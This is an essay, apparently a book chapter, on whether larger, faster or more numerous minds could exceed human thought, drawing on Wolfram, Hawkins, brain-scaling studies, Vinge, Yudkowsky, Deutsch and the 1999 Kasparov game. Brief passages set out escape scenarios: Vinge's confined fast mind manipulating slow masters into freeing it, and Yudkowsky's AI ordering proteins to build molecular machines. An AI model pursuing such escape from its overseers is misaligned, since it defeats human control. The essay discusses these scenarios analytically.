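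Wolfram makes a stronger argument about analogies between distant fields, such as applying an idea from relativity theory to biological evolution. A mind has to know both subjects to see such a connection, and no human brain can now hold even the basics of every field. Someone who knows three fields can compare three pairs of them, while a mind that knew 3,000 could compare about 4.5 million. Wolfram says this could take a larger brain "in a fundamental way" beyond us, but a human specialist in both fields could presumably follow any one of the analogies once it was explained. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of fields, so the larger brain would need a good sense of which comparisons to try.

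A thousandfold brain could probably control more limbs and handle more senses. People can fly helicopters, but nobody managed to control a four-rotor quadcopter until digital flight controllers took over most of the task. Wolfram thinks there were too many things to adjust at once. On whether a larger brain would do better, he says only that "one would think so", and suggests testing the idea with artificial networks. He also thinks the important quantity is the amount of brain relative to sensory input. If so, a brain that used all its new neurons for new eyes and arms might have none left for better thinking.

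He expects decisions to become slower. Small-brained animals generally react more quickly than large-brained ones, and a brain that considers more information before acting will probably take longer. His suggestion that larger-brained beings might form social ties too complicated for us to understand is much more speculative. He gives no example, saying only that such ties might need complicated diagrams to represent them.

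### One thread of experience

Wolfram thinks a brain with a thousand times as many neurons would still have a single stream of thought. He suggests that brains first evolved to decide where an animal should go next. An animal can't go in two directions at once, so its billions of neurons have to settle on one decision, in something like a majority vote. Extra neurons would only add votes to each decision. He thinks the need to settle on one decision is probably why people have a single thread of conscious experience and speak and write one word after another.

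A mind that could think several things at once, and let those thoughts split and merge, would need what Wolfram calls a multiway architecture. He imagines a language model that produces a branching network of texts instead of a single text. A group of people already has many threads of experience, joined by language, and he allows that an octopus might have more than one. His explanation for the single thread is plausible but hard to test, because almost every animal we could compare has one body to steer.

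Wolfram also thinks some things would be beyond a brain of any size. He suspects that no brain-like system could think directly in combinators, a notation invented over a century ago that can express any computation using almost nothing but rules for rearranging symbols. Most people find it almost impossible to read because it resembles nothing they know. Similarly, no brain could use a language in which listeners had to run an arbitrary program to work out what each sentence meant, because there would be no shortcut from the words to the meaning. He also argues that larger brains of our kind would perceive the same core laws of physics as we do, but this conclusion depends on his own unproven theory of physics.

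This limit comes partly from how Wolfram defines "brain-like". He uses the term for a system that turns a lot of sensory data into a small stream of decisions, using a fixed number of neurons and limited working memory. If engineers built a mind that could run long computations internally, he would say it was no longer brain-like rather than that a brain had overcome the limit. The machine Good imagined in 1965, a neural net with an ordinary computer attached, could run the combinators on the computer and study the results. Wolfram agrees that people and language models can already use computers in this way.

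He compares a person listening to such a mind to a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". Unlike the dog's owners, the larger mind could presumably simplify what it was saying enough for its listener to partly understand.

### A deeper cortex or a wider one

Wolfram says little about where the extra neurons would go. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain theory, was more specific in *On Intelligence* (2004). He described the cortex as a hierarchy of regions that learn sequences and predict what comes next. When a child learns to read, lower regions learn to recognise letters, and higher ones learn words, then phrases and sentences.

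Montana State University's *The Future of Intelligence*, a course outline of the eighth chapter of Hawkins's book, lists different inputs, more layers and denser layers as ways he thought an artificial cortex could have greater capacity than ours. His theory suggests that new inputs would let the machine learn patterns people can't sense. Extra layers on top of the hierarchy could learn patterns made of the most complex patterns a human cortex can learn, which is close to what Wolfram means by deeper abstraction. The theory also suggests that denser layers would store more patterns at the same level, so the machine would know more without thinking more abstractly. A thousandfold increase in neurons could therefore produce quite different minds, depending on how designers divided the extra neurons among these changes.

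Hawkins later changed his account of the cortex. In the talk *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, he proposed that a single cortical column, a small patch of cortex running through all its layers, can model a complete object by itself. The human cortex has about 150,000 of these columns. According to the foreword of his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), they work semi-autonomously, and what we perceive is "a kind of democratic consensus" among them.

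If that theory is right, depth may matter less than it seemed to in 2004, because even a single column doesn't have to wait for higher levels to assemble an object from its parts. A cortex with a thousand times as many neurons as a human's would have 150 million columns. It could model many more things, or assign more columns to each thing and judge more reliably. If the columns made independent random errors, averaging a thousand times as many would reduce the error by a factor of about 32. But columns that shared the same senses and had learned from the same experience wouldn't make independent errors, and averaging can't correct a mistake they all make. Neither version of the theory includes a test on a cortex larger than a human's.

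Hawkins thought people could build intelligent machines but did not expect the machines to act like humans. An artificial cortex without the older parts of the brain would closely resemble the brain in Stapledon's turret. Stapledon treated the lack of the older parts as disastrous for the brain's understanding of values, but Hawkins's plan for intelligent machines does not depend on those parts.

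### Five thousand times the wiring

Grey matter contains the bodies of neurons and their local connections, and white matter contains the long fibres, called axons, that connect distant areas. *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski, 2000) reported that the volume of white matter in mammals grows as roughly the 1.23 power of the volume of grey matter. A brain with a thousand times as much grey matter would therefore have about 4,900 times as much white matter (1,000 to the power of 1.23).

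Simple geometry explains most of the difference. Suppose the number of long fibres grows in proportion to the grey matter, and each fibre crosses a fixed share of the brain's width. A brain with a thousand times the volume is ten times as wide, so it would have a thousand times as many fibres, each ten times as long. That makes 10,000 times the wiring, which means wiring grows as the 4/3 power of volume. Real brains need less wiring than this because they don't keep all their neurons equally well connected.

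On these figures, the cortex of a brain with a thousand times as many neurons as ours would take up nearly three cubic metres, if grey matter grew in proportion to neurons. White matter would make up over three-quarters of it, compared with about two-fifths in ours. The cortex would be about fourteen times as wide, so signals travelling at the same speed would take about fourteen times as long to cross it. This gives a physical basis for Wolfram's guess that decisions would be slower, at least for a brain made of neurons.

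Researchers don't agree on the exact power. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured 45 species of mammals and found 1.28, which would mean about 6,900 times the wiring. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives 1.18 for monkeys, apes and humans, or about 3,500 times. Its margin of error runs from about 1.06 to 1.30, so the increase could be anywhere from about 1,500 to 7,900 times. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, a comparison of 14 primate species including humans, also found that white matter grows faster than grey.

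Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, reject a single law for all mammals. They find that the ratio of white to grey matter follows from the cortex's folding and thickness, and that brains do not keep their wiring as short as possible. Their objection makes it riskier to apply one formula to a brain hundreds of times larger than any that has existed, but long fibres in such a brain would still take up a lot of space.

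Large brains limit their wiring by connecting a smaller share of their parts directly. Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, calculated that the share of neurons each neuron connects to is inversely proportional to the cube root of grey matter volume. In a brain a thousand times larger, that share would be a tenth of what it is now. Changizi also found that a signal can travel between almost any two neurons in about two steps, whatever the size of the brain, so the parts could still communicate, though more of the signals would be local. *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* compares mice, marmosets and macaques and suggests that larger brains have fewer long-range connections between different systems.

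This is a difficulty for Wolfram's profile. A brain can spot an analogy between relativity and evolution only if the parts that store its knowledge of each exchange a lot of information. If most connections are local, a very large brain could, like a group of specialists who rarely meet, know both subjects and still not notice what they have in common.

### The size at which a brain stops gaining

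Michel Hofman, a Dutch neuroscientist, argues that a brain built like ours would stop gaining processing capacity long before it had a thousand times as many neurons. In *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), he estimates that capacity peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times that of a modern human brain.

Hofman extends the trends in primate brains to larger sizes. As a brain grows, the neocortex and its wiring take up a larger share of it. The other parts, such as the cerebellum and brain stem, also grow at first, but they would begin to shrink once the brain reached about 3,500 cubic centimetres. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres they would disappear, leaving only cortex. Hofman thinks a brain larger than about 3,500 cubic centimetres would be worse at combining information, even though it would have more cortical neurons.

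Two other calculations that he reports point to similar sizes. In one, the openings through which fibres pass from the folds of the cortex to the white matter have their greatest total area at a brain size of 2,800 cubic centimetres. In the other, Peter Cochrane and colleagues modelled how much information a human-type brain could process per second, given the speed of its axons and the number of connections between its neurons. They found that the best size is about twice the present size, but that human brains already process information at a rate within 20 to 30% of the optimum. Doubling the brain would therefore increase its processing by no more than about 43%.

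None of these calculations measures thinking. Hofman infers a loss of ability from the shrinking of the lower brain, and he says his limit assumes a constant design. The African elephant's brain is larger than 3,500 cubic centimetres and has an enormous cerebellum, so large brains with other proportions can work well. Hofman accepts that new structures might evolve, though he sees no gradual path to a better brain within the present design. His figure is best read as an estimate of how large a primate brain could evolve to be without a change in design.

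An artificial brain would avoid several of these limits. *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence* points out that engineers can increase an AI system's computing power by adding servers, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. An artificial brain would still have to shed heat, but it wouldn't depend on blood to do so. Hofman thinks heat and energy would not limit even a biological brain until it was at least ten times its present size. At 640 watts for each brain-sized unit, a thousand units would use less than a thousandth of the power available at New Carlisle. Electronic signals travel far faster than nerve impulses, and one cable can carry many streams of data, while an axon carries a single train of pulses. Designers could also choose the size of whatever replaces the cerebellum or brain stem.

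The designers would still have to decide which parts to connect. According to Hofman, a network in which every unit connects directly to every other has U(U − 1) connections, where U is the number of units. Ten units need 90 connections, and ten thousand need almost a hundred million. A thousand times as many units therefore need about a million times as many connections, whether they are made of cells or silicon. A large machine could not keep adding connections at that rate as it grew, so its designers would have to leave most pairs of units without a direct link, and some of the analogies Wolfram hopes for might depend on one of those missing links.

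## A dog's mind or a human mind run a million times faster

A larger brain needs more wiring, but a brain that only runs faster can keep the connections it has. Speed is also the easiest improvement to picture, since we can imagine a familiar mind running faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

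Vinge evidently expected that speed alone would not give a dog's mind human insight. He called a human-equivalent mind that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and although he found it hard to say what it would be like, he thought the difference would be profound. He added that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up, but that would change its design as well as its speed.

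A dog's mind run a million times faster would live through a thousand years in just under nine hours. It would have eleven days to make a decision that takes an ordinary dog one second, such as which way to jump for a ball. It would probably still not discover arithmetic. The world's hundreds of millions of dogs together live through far more than a thousand years every day, and none has discovered it. The comparison is inexact, though, because no single dog remembers all that experience.

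A mind that lives for a very long time may also stop learning. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". A human mind running a million times faster would experience that much time in about a day.

Vinge thought even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a few years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with some "helpful advice" that got him freed. Three years of planning for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters.

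### A year of thought in half a minute

Yudkowsky also describes a human mind that runs a million times faster. It would complete a year of thought every 31 seconds and cover the time from Socrates to Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, in 20.9 hours, counting the roughly 2,380 years between their births.

Bostrom describes a slower case in a passage that appears in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). He imagines an emulation, a hypothetical working copy of a particular human brain, running on a computer at ten thousand times normal speed. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours. (A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so an hour and a quarter would be closer.)

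*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues that existing hardware is fast enough for this. A transistor can switch at least ten million times for each time a neuron fires. Even if matching one firing took a thousand switches in a row, a digital mind could think ten thousand times faster than a person.

According to the supplement, this is an estimate of what physics allows, and nobody knows how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron's decision to fire. Real AI systems need many clock ticks for each step of thought. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that a transformer, the standard design for language models, normally passes information through its layers one after another. Engineers can run the two main parts of each layer at the same time, but this only roughly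 halves the number of sequential steps.

Total computation is less of an obstacle. The New Carlisle data centre has 1.6 million brain-sized units, so in theory it could run a single human-like mind 1.6 million times faster than normal if its parts never had to wait for one another.

### What speed adds to a mind

A faster mind can complete a longer chain of steps, each depending on the one before, in the same time. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used their "hundred-step rule" to show how short these chains must be in a human brain. If neurons fire about a hundred times per second and a person recognises a face in one second, the brain can go through only about a hundred steps in sequence. The visual cortex may perform billions of operations in that second, but it must do most of them in parallel.

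Computers can run much longer chains of steps. Yudkowsky estimates that a processor from 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ operations one after another in a day. If people had talked nonstop for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, their conversation would contain only about 10¹² remarks. He acknowledges that a remark involves far more thought than one operation on a chip.

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody discovered electricity, however many people worked on it. Yudkowsky points out that the chip maker Intel does not try to produce new generations of chips in half the time by hiring twice as many researchers. He infers that Intel expects its most valuable discoveries to depend on other discoveries its researchers have yet to make. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested to him that Intel may also be waiting for discoveries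 from outside the company.

People can extend a chain of discoveries by passing them on, but each generation first has to spend years learning what earlier ones found. A fast mind would only have to learn it once, provided it didn't forget. It might therefore find a proof that takes ten thousand years of continuous thought at human speed, which no human could do alone. Speed alone would not put such a proof beyond humans in principle, because a human with the same patience and a long enough life would go through the same steps and reach the same result.

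Yudkowsky doesn't count people who merely think faster as superintelligences. At seventeen, he used to ask what would happen if computing speeds doubled every eighteen months and computers were doing the research. By 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster computers, and he notes that the dominant species on the planet isn't the one that evolved the fastest neurons.

### Waiting for experiments

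If a programmer thought a million times faster, waiting 31 seconds for a program to run would feel like waiting a year. Waiting for experiments would feel much longer. Kelly has criticised "thinkism", the idea that a machine could transform science mainly by thinking very fast. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading everything in print and thinking about it, because many of the necessary experiments haven't been done.

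Yudkowsky accepts that this is a real limit in some fields. Astronomers have to share telescopes, so thinking twice as fast might not speed up their work. Physicists have to wait for particle accelerators. But in pure mathematics, almost nothing held researchers up except the speed of their thinking, at least when he wrote in 2013.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. If thinking takes 90% of the time in a research project and experiments take the other 10%, even an infinitely fast thinker will finish only ten times sooner. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a room from an anime where time passes faster inside than outside. It finds surprisingly few good uses for the room, partly because of Amdahl's law and partly because people would suffer so much inside. It concludes that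 a brain emulation would avoid or reduce most of these problems and could make good use of its speed.

One of Yudkowsky's replies to the objection about experiments is that most laboratories close at night so their researchers can sleep, which suggests that human thought limits research more than equipment does. This is good evidence about research at its present speed. But a laboratory open eight hours a day can only triple the use of its instruments by staying open 24 hours a day, and a mind running a million times faster would soon reach that limit.

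He also expects that if slow instruments were holding it back, a sensible mind would focus on making faster ones. Nobody can speed up human brains at present, so laboratories have had little reason to make their equipment much faster than the people using it. He concedes that new instruments would take time to build, which could slow a machine's progress.

His example of a shortcut is predicting how proteins fold. He argued in 2013 that if an AI could do this by thought alone, it could order custom-made proteins from laboratories and use them to build molecular machines, which could then build faster tools. Some laboratories promised delivery in 72 hours, which would feel like about 8,200 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

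In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, solved much of the problem of predicting protein structures. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a powerful mind could learn a great deal from existing data. But scientists took decades to collect those measurements, and nobody has yet built the molecular machines he described.

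Yudkowsky prefers to picture a fast mind as a whole civilisation in a box with slow internet access, and thinks the image of a spirit trapped in a statue is misleading. The civilisation would make the most of every piece of information that came in and look for quicker ways to affect the world. His story *That Alien Message* is about a civilisation in a similar position, whose people have an average IQ of 140 and have to work out why the stars are growing brighter and dimmer. A story can't settle how much there is to learn from scarce data, but it helps explain why he expects the delay to look short from outside the box.

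### The argument that humans can understand anything

If a dog could not learn arithmetic even with a thousand extra years to think, perhaps there are also ideas that a person could not understand in that time. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there are no such ideas. He calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. In his view, other minds could surpass ours only in speed and memory.

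A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that it can simulate any physical process, including those in an alien's brain or a superintelligence's circuits. Since people can work through any program by hand, they could eventually perform any calculation that another mind can.

Understanding takes more than calculation, so Deutsch adds that people can invent explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones in any subject. They can also improve their own methods of thinking and invent new concepts when the old ones fail. If an explanation is too long to remember, they can use notes and computers. Deutsch thinks that anyone who claims people still couldn't understand it is claiming that the world is inexplicable, and he likens this to appealing to the supernatural.

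He compares the step to universality with the invention of better number systems. A tally needs another mark for each object, and Roman numerals need new symbols for very large numbers. Ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number, so a later system might write numbers more compactly but could not write more of them. If human thought has made a similar jump and dogs' thought has not, we can't infer anything about minds above ours from Vinge's dog.

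The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. Whole numbers can be as large as you like, but none of them equals the fraction 1/3, so a system can be universal for one kind of thing and still leave out another. Deutsch believes that humans can explain everything that anyone could explain, but the success of science so far can't prove that, because people would not know about the explanations they had missed.

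The Australian novelist Greg Egan included a similar idea in *Schild's Ladder* (2002), whose characters live in a distant future with fast computers but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky attributes this to the novel's fictional "General Intelligence Theorem", under which a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. He thinks the theorem was obviously inspired by the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that a universal computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

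### Simulating von Neumann on paper

Yudkowsky replies that many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. He thinks some of them probably never could. If one of these people were immortal, never got bored and had an endless paper tape, they could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand. The simulated von Neumann could do linear algebra, but the person simulating him would still not understand it.

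If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person working by hand performs one, simulating a single second of von Neumann's thought would take about 32 million years. Yudkowsky's point, which does not depend on the time required, is that the concepts needed for linear algebra would be represented on the tape, and the person's own brain would contain nothing suitable for working with them.

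He notes that this resembles a common reply to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, which may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. In Yudkowsky's example, the person and the tape may likewise understand linear algebra together.

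The example refutes the argument from computation alone. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse would also count as universal by that standard, as most complex systems would, yet it would achieve less than a person over any period we care about. This objection is stronger against Egan's theorem than against Deutsch, who does not consider mice universal explainers because they do not create explanations, however long they live.

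Deutsch could also object that the person with the tape could ask the simulated von Neumann for lessons instead of copying symbols. With unlimited time, von Neumann could break each idea into smaller pieces and try a million different explanations. Students who fail linear algebra have had a few months and perhaps a bad teacher, so their failure doesn't show that they would never learn it. Neither Yudkowsky nor Deutsch has evidence for his view of whether they eventually would.

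Even if Yudkowsky is right about these students, other people do understand linear algebra, so his example shows at most that some people cannot understand things that others can. To conclude that some thoughts are beyond every human, we have to assume that even a mind like von Neumann's has such limits. That is plausible, since there is no obvious reason why the best human brain should be able to understand everything, but it is an extrapolation.

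The disagreement also depends on what we count as help. Deutsch holds that people can add to their memory without becoming a different kind of mind. If an idea requires someone to grasp a thousand connections at once, paper can store the connections but won't let the reader see them all together, whereas extra memory inside the brain might. Deutsch could then be right that a person with the extra memory understood the idea, even though it remained new in principle to people with ordinary brains.

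Yudkowsky thinks people are still below the real threshold of generality, if one exists. A mind above it could quickly form suitable concepts for almost any problem that has a solution, perhaps by rewriting its own code. He acknowledges that every future technology we can imagine seems within reach of human abstraction, but he does not consider this strong evidence that a greater capacity for abstraction would be useless.

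### Closed minds in philosophy

Philosophers were debating whether some thoughts are closed to certain minds before they considered superintelligence. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people who never developed beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, but it would still be true. If they were the only people, he argued, they would be wrong to conclude that reality contained only what they could conceive. Adults may likewise be unable to conceive of some of reality. Deutsch can answer that the nine-year-olds lack an ability that adults have, and that Nagel hasn't shown that adults lack one too.

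Colin McGinn proposed an actual example in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. He argued that humans are closed to the theory that explains how brains produce consciousness, and that this is an ordinary natural theory that another kind of mind might understand.

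Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry objected in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that humans can represent some theories that defy their intuition. For example, physicists can state quantum mechanics exactly and use it to make predictions, even though many of them say that nobody really understands it. If "following" a thought means being able to represent it and reason with it, McGinn hasn't shown that consciousness is closed to us. If it means that the thought feels intelligible, some of our best physics may already be partly closed to us.

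### Talents that no human has

Bostrom makes a different case for minds that are better than ours in quality, based on abilities that some people lack. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum simple tunes, though they may be capable in other ways. Some people have similar difficulty understanding social situations. Bostrom infers that these abilities depend on specialised circuits in the brain, and that general intelligence can't fully replace those circuits.

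Bostrom argues that since some people lack a talent that most humans have, all humans may lack talents that another mind could have. Such a mind might need no more computing power than a human brain. Humans evolved circuits for recognising faces and learning languages, but faced no selection pressure to evolve circuits for designing software or understanding economies. Bostrom suggests that the human brain may be so badly suited to philosophy that even the greatest philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs".

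Such talents are quite likely to exist, because natural selection has tried only a small number of possible brains and favoured only what helped them to reproduce. They would matter a great deal in practice. A person given a photograph as a list of a million brightness values could compare the numbers for years without recognising a friend's face, but would recognise it immediately in the picture. A mind that could see the structure of an economy as easily as we see a face would reach conclusions that no human economist could reach unaided.

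A talent that humans lack doesn't necessarily produce thoughts that are new in principle, however. Someone with amusia can learn to read music, measure the frequencies of the notes and work out that two tunes are the same. They can also explain why, though they work slowly and don't hear what other people hear. A human could perhaps check the economic mind's conclusions in the same laborious way. Whether the human would still be missing something essential again depends on what "understanding" includes.

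### Pinker and Aaronson on superintelligence

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that there is any single quality that a superintelligence would have more of. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's argument, with his own reply, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real about people, because those who do well on one part of a test tend to do well on the others. But he compares an IQ score to an overall score for cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, though engineers learn nothing from that about how to build a "supervehicle".

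Pinker likens superintelligence to the powers of Superman, who can fly, see through walls and lift enormous weights. Anyone can imagine that combination, but machines that do these things use a different technology for each. No single bodily quality called "superpower" provides them all, and giving an athlete more steroids would not produce one. He points out that in the 1970s simple programs could already beat people at remembering strings of digits and at several other parts of IQ tests, but this did not help the programs drive cars or cure cancer.

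Aaronson replies that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have made the same objection to computers. The idea of a single device that could play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult calculations would have seemed absurd. Each task was hard, as the sceptic would have thought, but a general-purpose machine could still do them all.

Pinker also argued that recent successes in AI came from engineering aimed at particular problems. That point was stronger in 2022 than it is now, since one language model can write software, translate and solve mathematical problems. He gave driving as an example of a task that was still years if not decades away, but Waymo has since begun carrying paying passengers without human drivers in several American cities. His main objection still holds in a narrower form, which is that a system can be good at many tasks without having one underlying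 quality that will keep growing as its makers add hardware.

Aaronson defines superintelligence without an IQ scale, as a mind that would be to von Neumann, in understanding and insight, as von Neumann was to an average person. He sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit. He notes that constraints such as the birth canal limited their size, and that our ancestors gained nothing from being good at algebraic number theory.

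These are good reasons to expect that better minds are possible, but Aaronson's definition does not require thoughts that are new in principle. Ordinary mathematicians can check von Neumann's proofs, even though most could never have found them. A mind as far above him as he was above the average might write proofs that he could check but not find.

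## Fifty thousand players against Kasparov

Larger and faster minds are still hypothetical, but large groups of minds are common, and one of them played chess against the best player in the world. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov began an internet game against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and about 5,000 of them voted on a typical move. Kasparov had 12 hours to choose each move. Four players aged 14 to 19 then had 12 hours to write recommendations, and everyone else had 18 hours to discuss them and vote. A grandmaster, Daniel King, wrote a commentary. The team played whichever move got the most votes, even without a majority.

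Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into a game.

Yudkowsky treats the game as a test of many separate brains against one. If a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, 5,000 voters together had 5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounds up to 10¹⁸, and they still lost. He thinks they lost partly because Kasparov's synapses could exchange information directly, while the voters had to put their thoughts into words. A player who had analysed part of a position couldn't copy that state of mind into a hundred teammates, have each explore a slightly different continuation, and then merge the results. The team could communicate only through a forum and votes, and links between brains that were faster than speech might have helped.

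Yudkowsky accepts that the comparison may look unfair, since many of the voters were too weak to contribute much. He replies that human groups always have this problem, because every new expert needs years of training and nobody knows how to train another Kasparov. He also says the team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone. That is hard to check, because the people sending in analysis included Alexander Khalifman, who won one of the two rival world championships while the game was in progress.

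### How the team lost

Having many players had not been enough in an earlier game. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, easily beat a team of internet voters, so the organisers of the 1999 game added the young advisers to prevent a repeat.

One of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, became the centre of the team. She found a tenth move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and it put Kasparov under pressure. She also kept a branching record of every continuation that people on the forum had suggested or refuted, so that they didn't repeat each other's work. Stronger players began sending her their ideas. Her recommendation won every vote from the tenth move to the fiftieth.

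Computer analysis has since proved that the position after the 50th move was a draw if both sides played perfectly, and that it was still a draw when the team chose its 54th move. The other three advisers recommended moves that would have held the draw, but the voters followed Krush, whose move gave Kasparov a forced win.

After the game, Kasparov said he had been reading the team's forum, which let him follow their thinking without revealing his own. Yudkowsky added a note that this substantially weakens the evidence. Kasparov also consulted two other grandmasters at times, and the team used chess programs, so both sides had outside help. The game is better evidence that organisation matters than that one brain can beat thousands. A well-organised crowd kept the position drawn against the world's best player for 53 moves, and a different vote on the 54th might have saved the game.

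### The arithmetic of dividing work

Amdahl's law limits how much a fast thinker gains when experiments are slow, and it also limits how much a crowd gains from adding people. Suppose workers can divide a share p of a job among themselves, and one person has to do the rest. N workers then finish the job 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast as one worker would. If they can divide 95% of the job, 10,000 workers are only 19.96 times as fast, and adding more can't raise that above 20. For 10,000 workers to be even 5,000 times as fast, the part they can't divide would have to be about one ten-thousandth of the job.

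Research doesn't have a fixed list of tasks, so economists use a different rule. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones assumed that the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, λ (lambda). If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is less than 1, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

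Estimates of λ vary widely. In *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent–R&D Ratio* (1993), Samuel Kortum cited estimates from 0.1 to 0.6 for how the number of patents rises with research spending. The table compares both ends of that range with Amdahl's law.

| Workers | Speed-up if 95% of the job divides | Research output if λ = 0.6 | Research output if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
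| 100 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 63 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 251 | 2.5 |

Under the economists' rule, there is no ceiling on what a group can do as it grows, but each addition brings less than the one before. The estimates are a rough guide at best, because a patent may cover a great invention or a trivial one, and a rule that fits companies of ordinary size may not fit a workforce thousands of times larger. Growth models often assume values between 0.5 and 1.

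### Why more scientists have not meant faster science

Yudkowsky believes science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra people. The number of scientists grew enormously in the twentieth century, yet he sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admits he is judging many fields from a great distance.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured something similar in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated research productivity by dividing the rate of progress in a field by the number of researchers in it, estimating that number from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the end of the period they studied, this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American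 economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

Crowding alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large. If λ were 0.5, 18 times as many researchers would still have made discoveries 4.2 times as fast, provided that new ideas were as easy to find as before. Chips kept improving at about the same rate, so at that λ ideas must have become about four times harder to find. If λ were lower, crowding would explain more of the fall.

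Yudkowsky considers whether problems get harder at about the rate that fields add scientists. He can believe this of a single company such as Intel, which plans its research centrally, but he finds it hard to see how whole fields could keep this balance with nobody coordinating them. In Jones's model, the balance arises without coordination. If each advance makes the next one harder and the number of researchers grows steadily, progress settles at a steady rate. Discoveries that come too fast make the remaining problems harder more quickly than new researchers arrive, which slows progress, and the growing workforce catches up when discoveries come too slowly.

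Another of his explanations is that important discoveries depend on earlier ones, so extra scientists have little to do until somebody finishes the current step. His less flattering explanations are that scientists may refuse to give up old theories, so a field has to wait for them to retire, and that universities may know how to produce people who publish papers but not good scientists. He also suggests that an organisation has room for only one to five "heroes", and that other talented people stop trying once those places are full, though he doesn't find this overwhelmingly plausible.

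If the problems are hard to divide, a million machines will run into the same difficulty as a million people, but if the trouble comes from human stubbornness, status and bureaucracy, machines might avoid much of it. Yudkowsky favours the second explanation, but Bloom and his colleagues give good reason to think a large part of the difficulty lies in the problems.

### Yudkowsky's ranking

Of the four ways to use extra hardware, Yudkowsky expects the least from running more minds and the most from designing better ones, with larger and faster minds in between. He gave many of his reasons in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They debated whether one machine could improve itself quickly enough to leave everyone else behind, or whether progress would come from a whole economy of machines and people.

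Yudkowsky pointed out that four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human, but cannot do what one human can. He also compared a thousand scientists who had collectively read every paper in a field with one "superscientist" who had read them all. The superscientist could notice a connection between two papers by remembering both, while the thousand could find it only if the right two people happened to talk.

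In favor of speed, he argued that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, although both groups put in 10,000 years of work. Under the economists' rule, if λ is 0.6 and ideas don't get harder to find, the hundred researchers would achieve about six times as much. But speed also has limits, since a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a person does in one.

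The chimpanzee examples are better evidence that brain design matters than that brain size does. Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, so comparing one human with four chimpanzees doesn't show whether one large human-like brain would outdo several ordinary ones.

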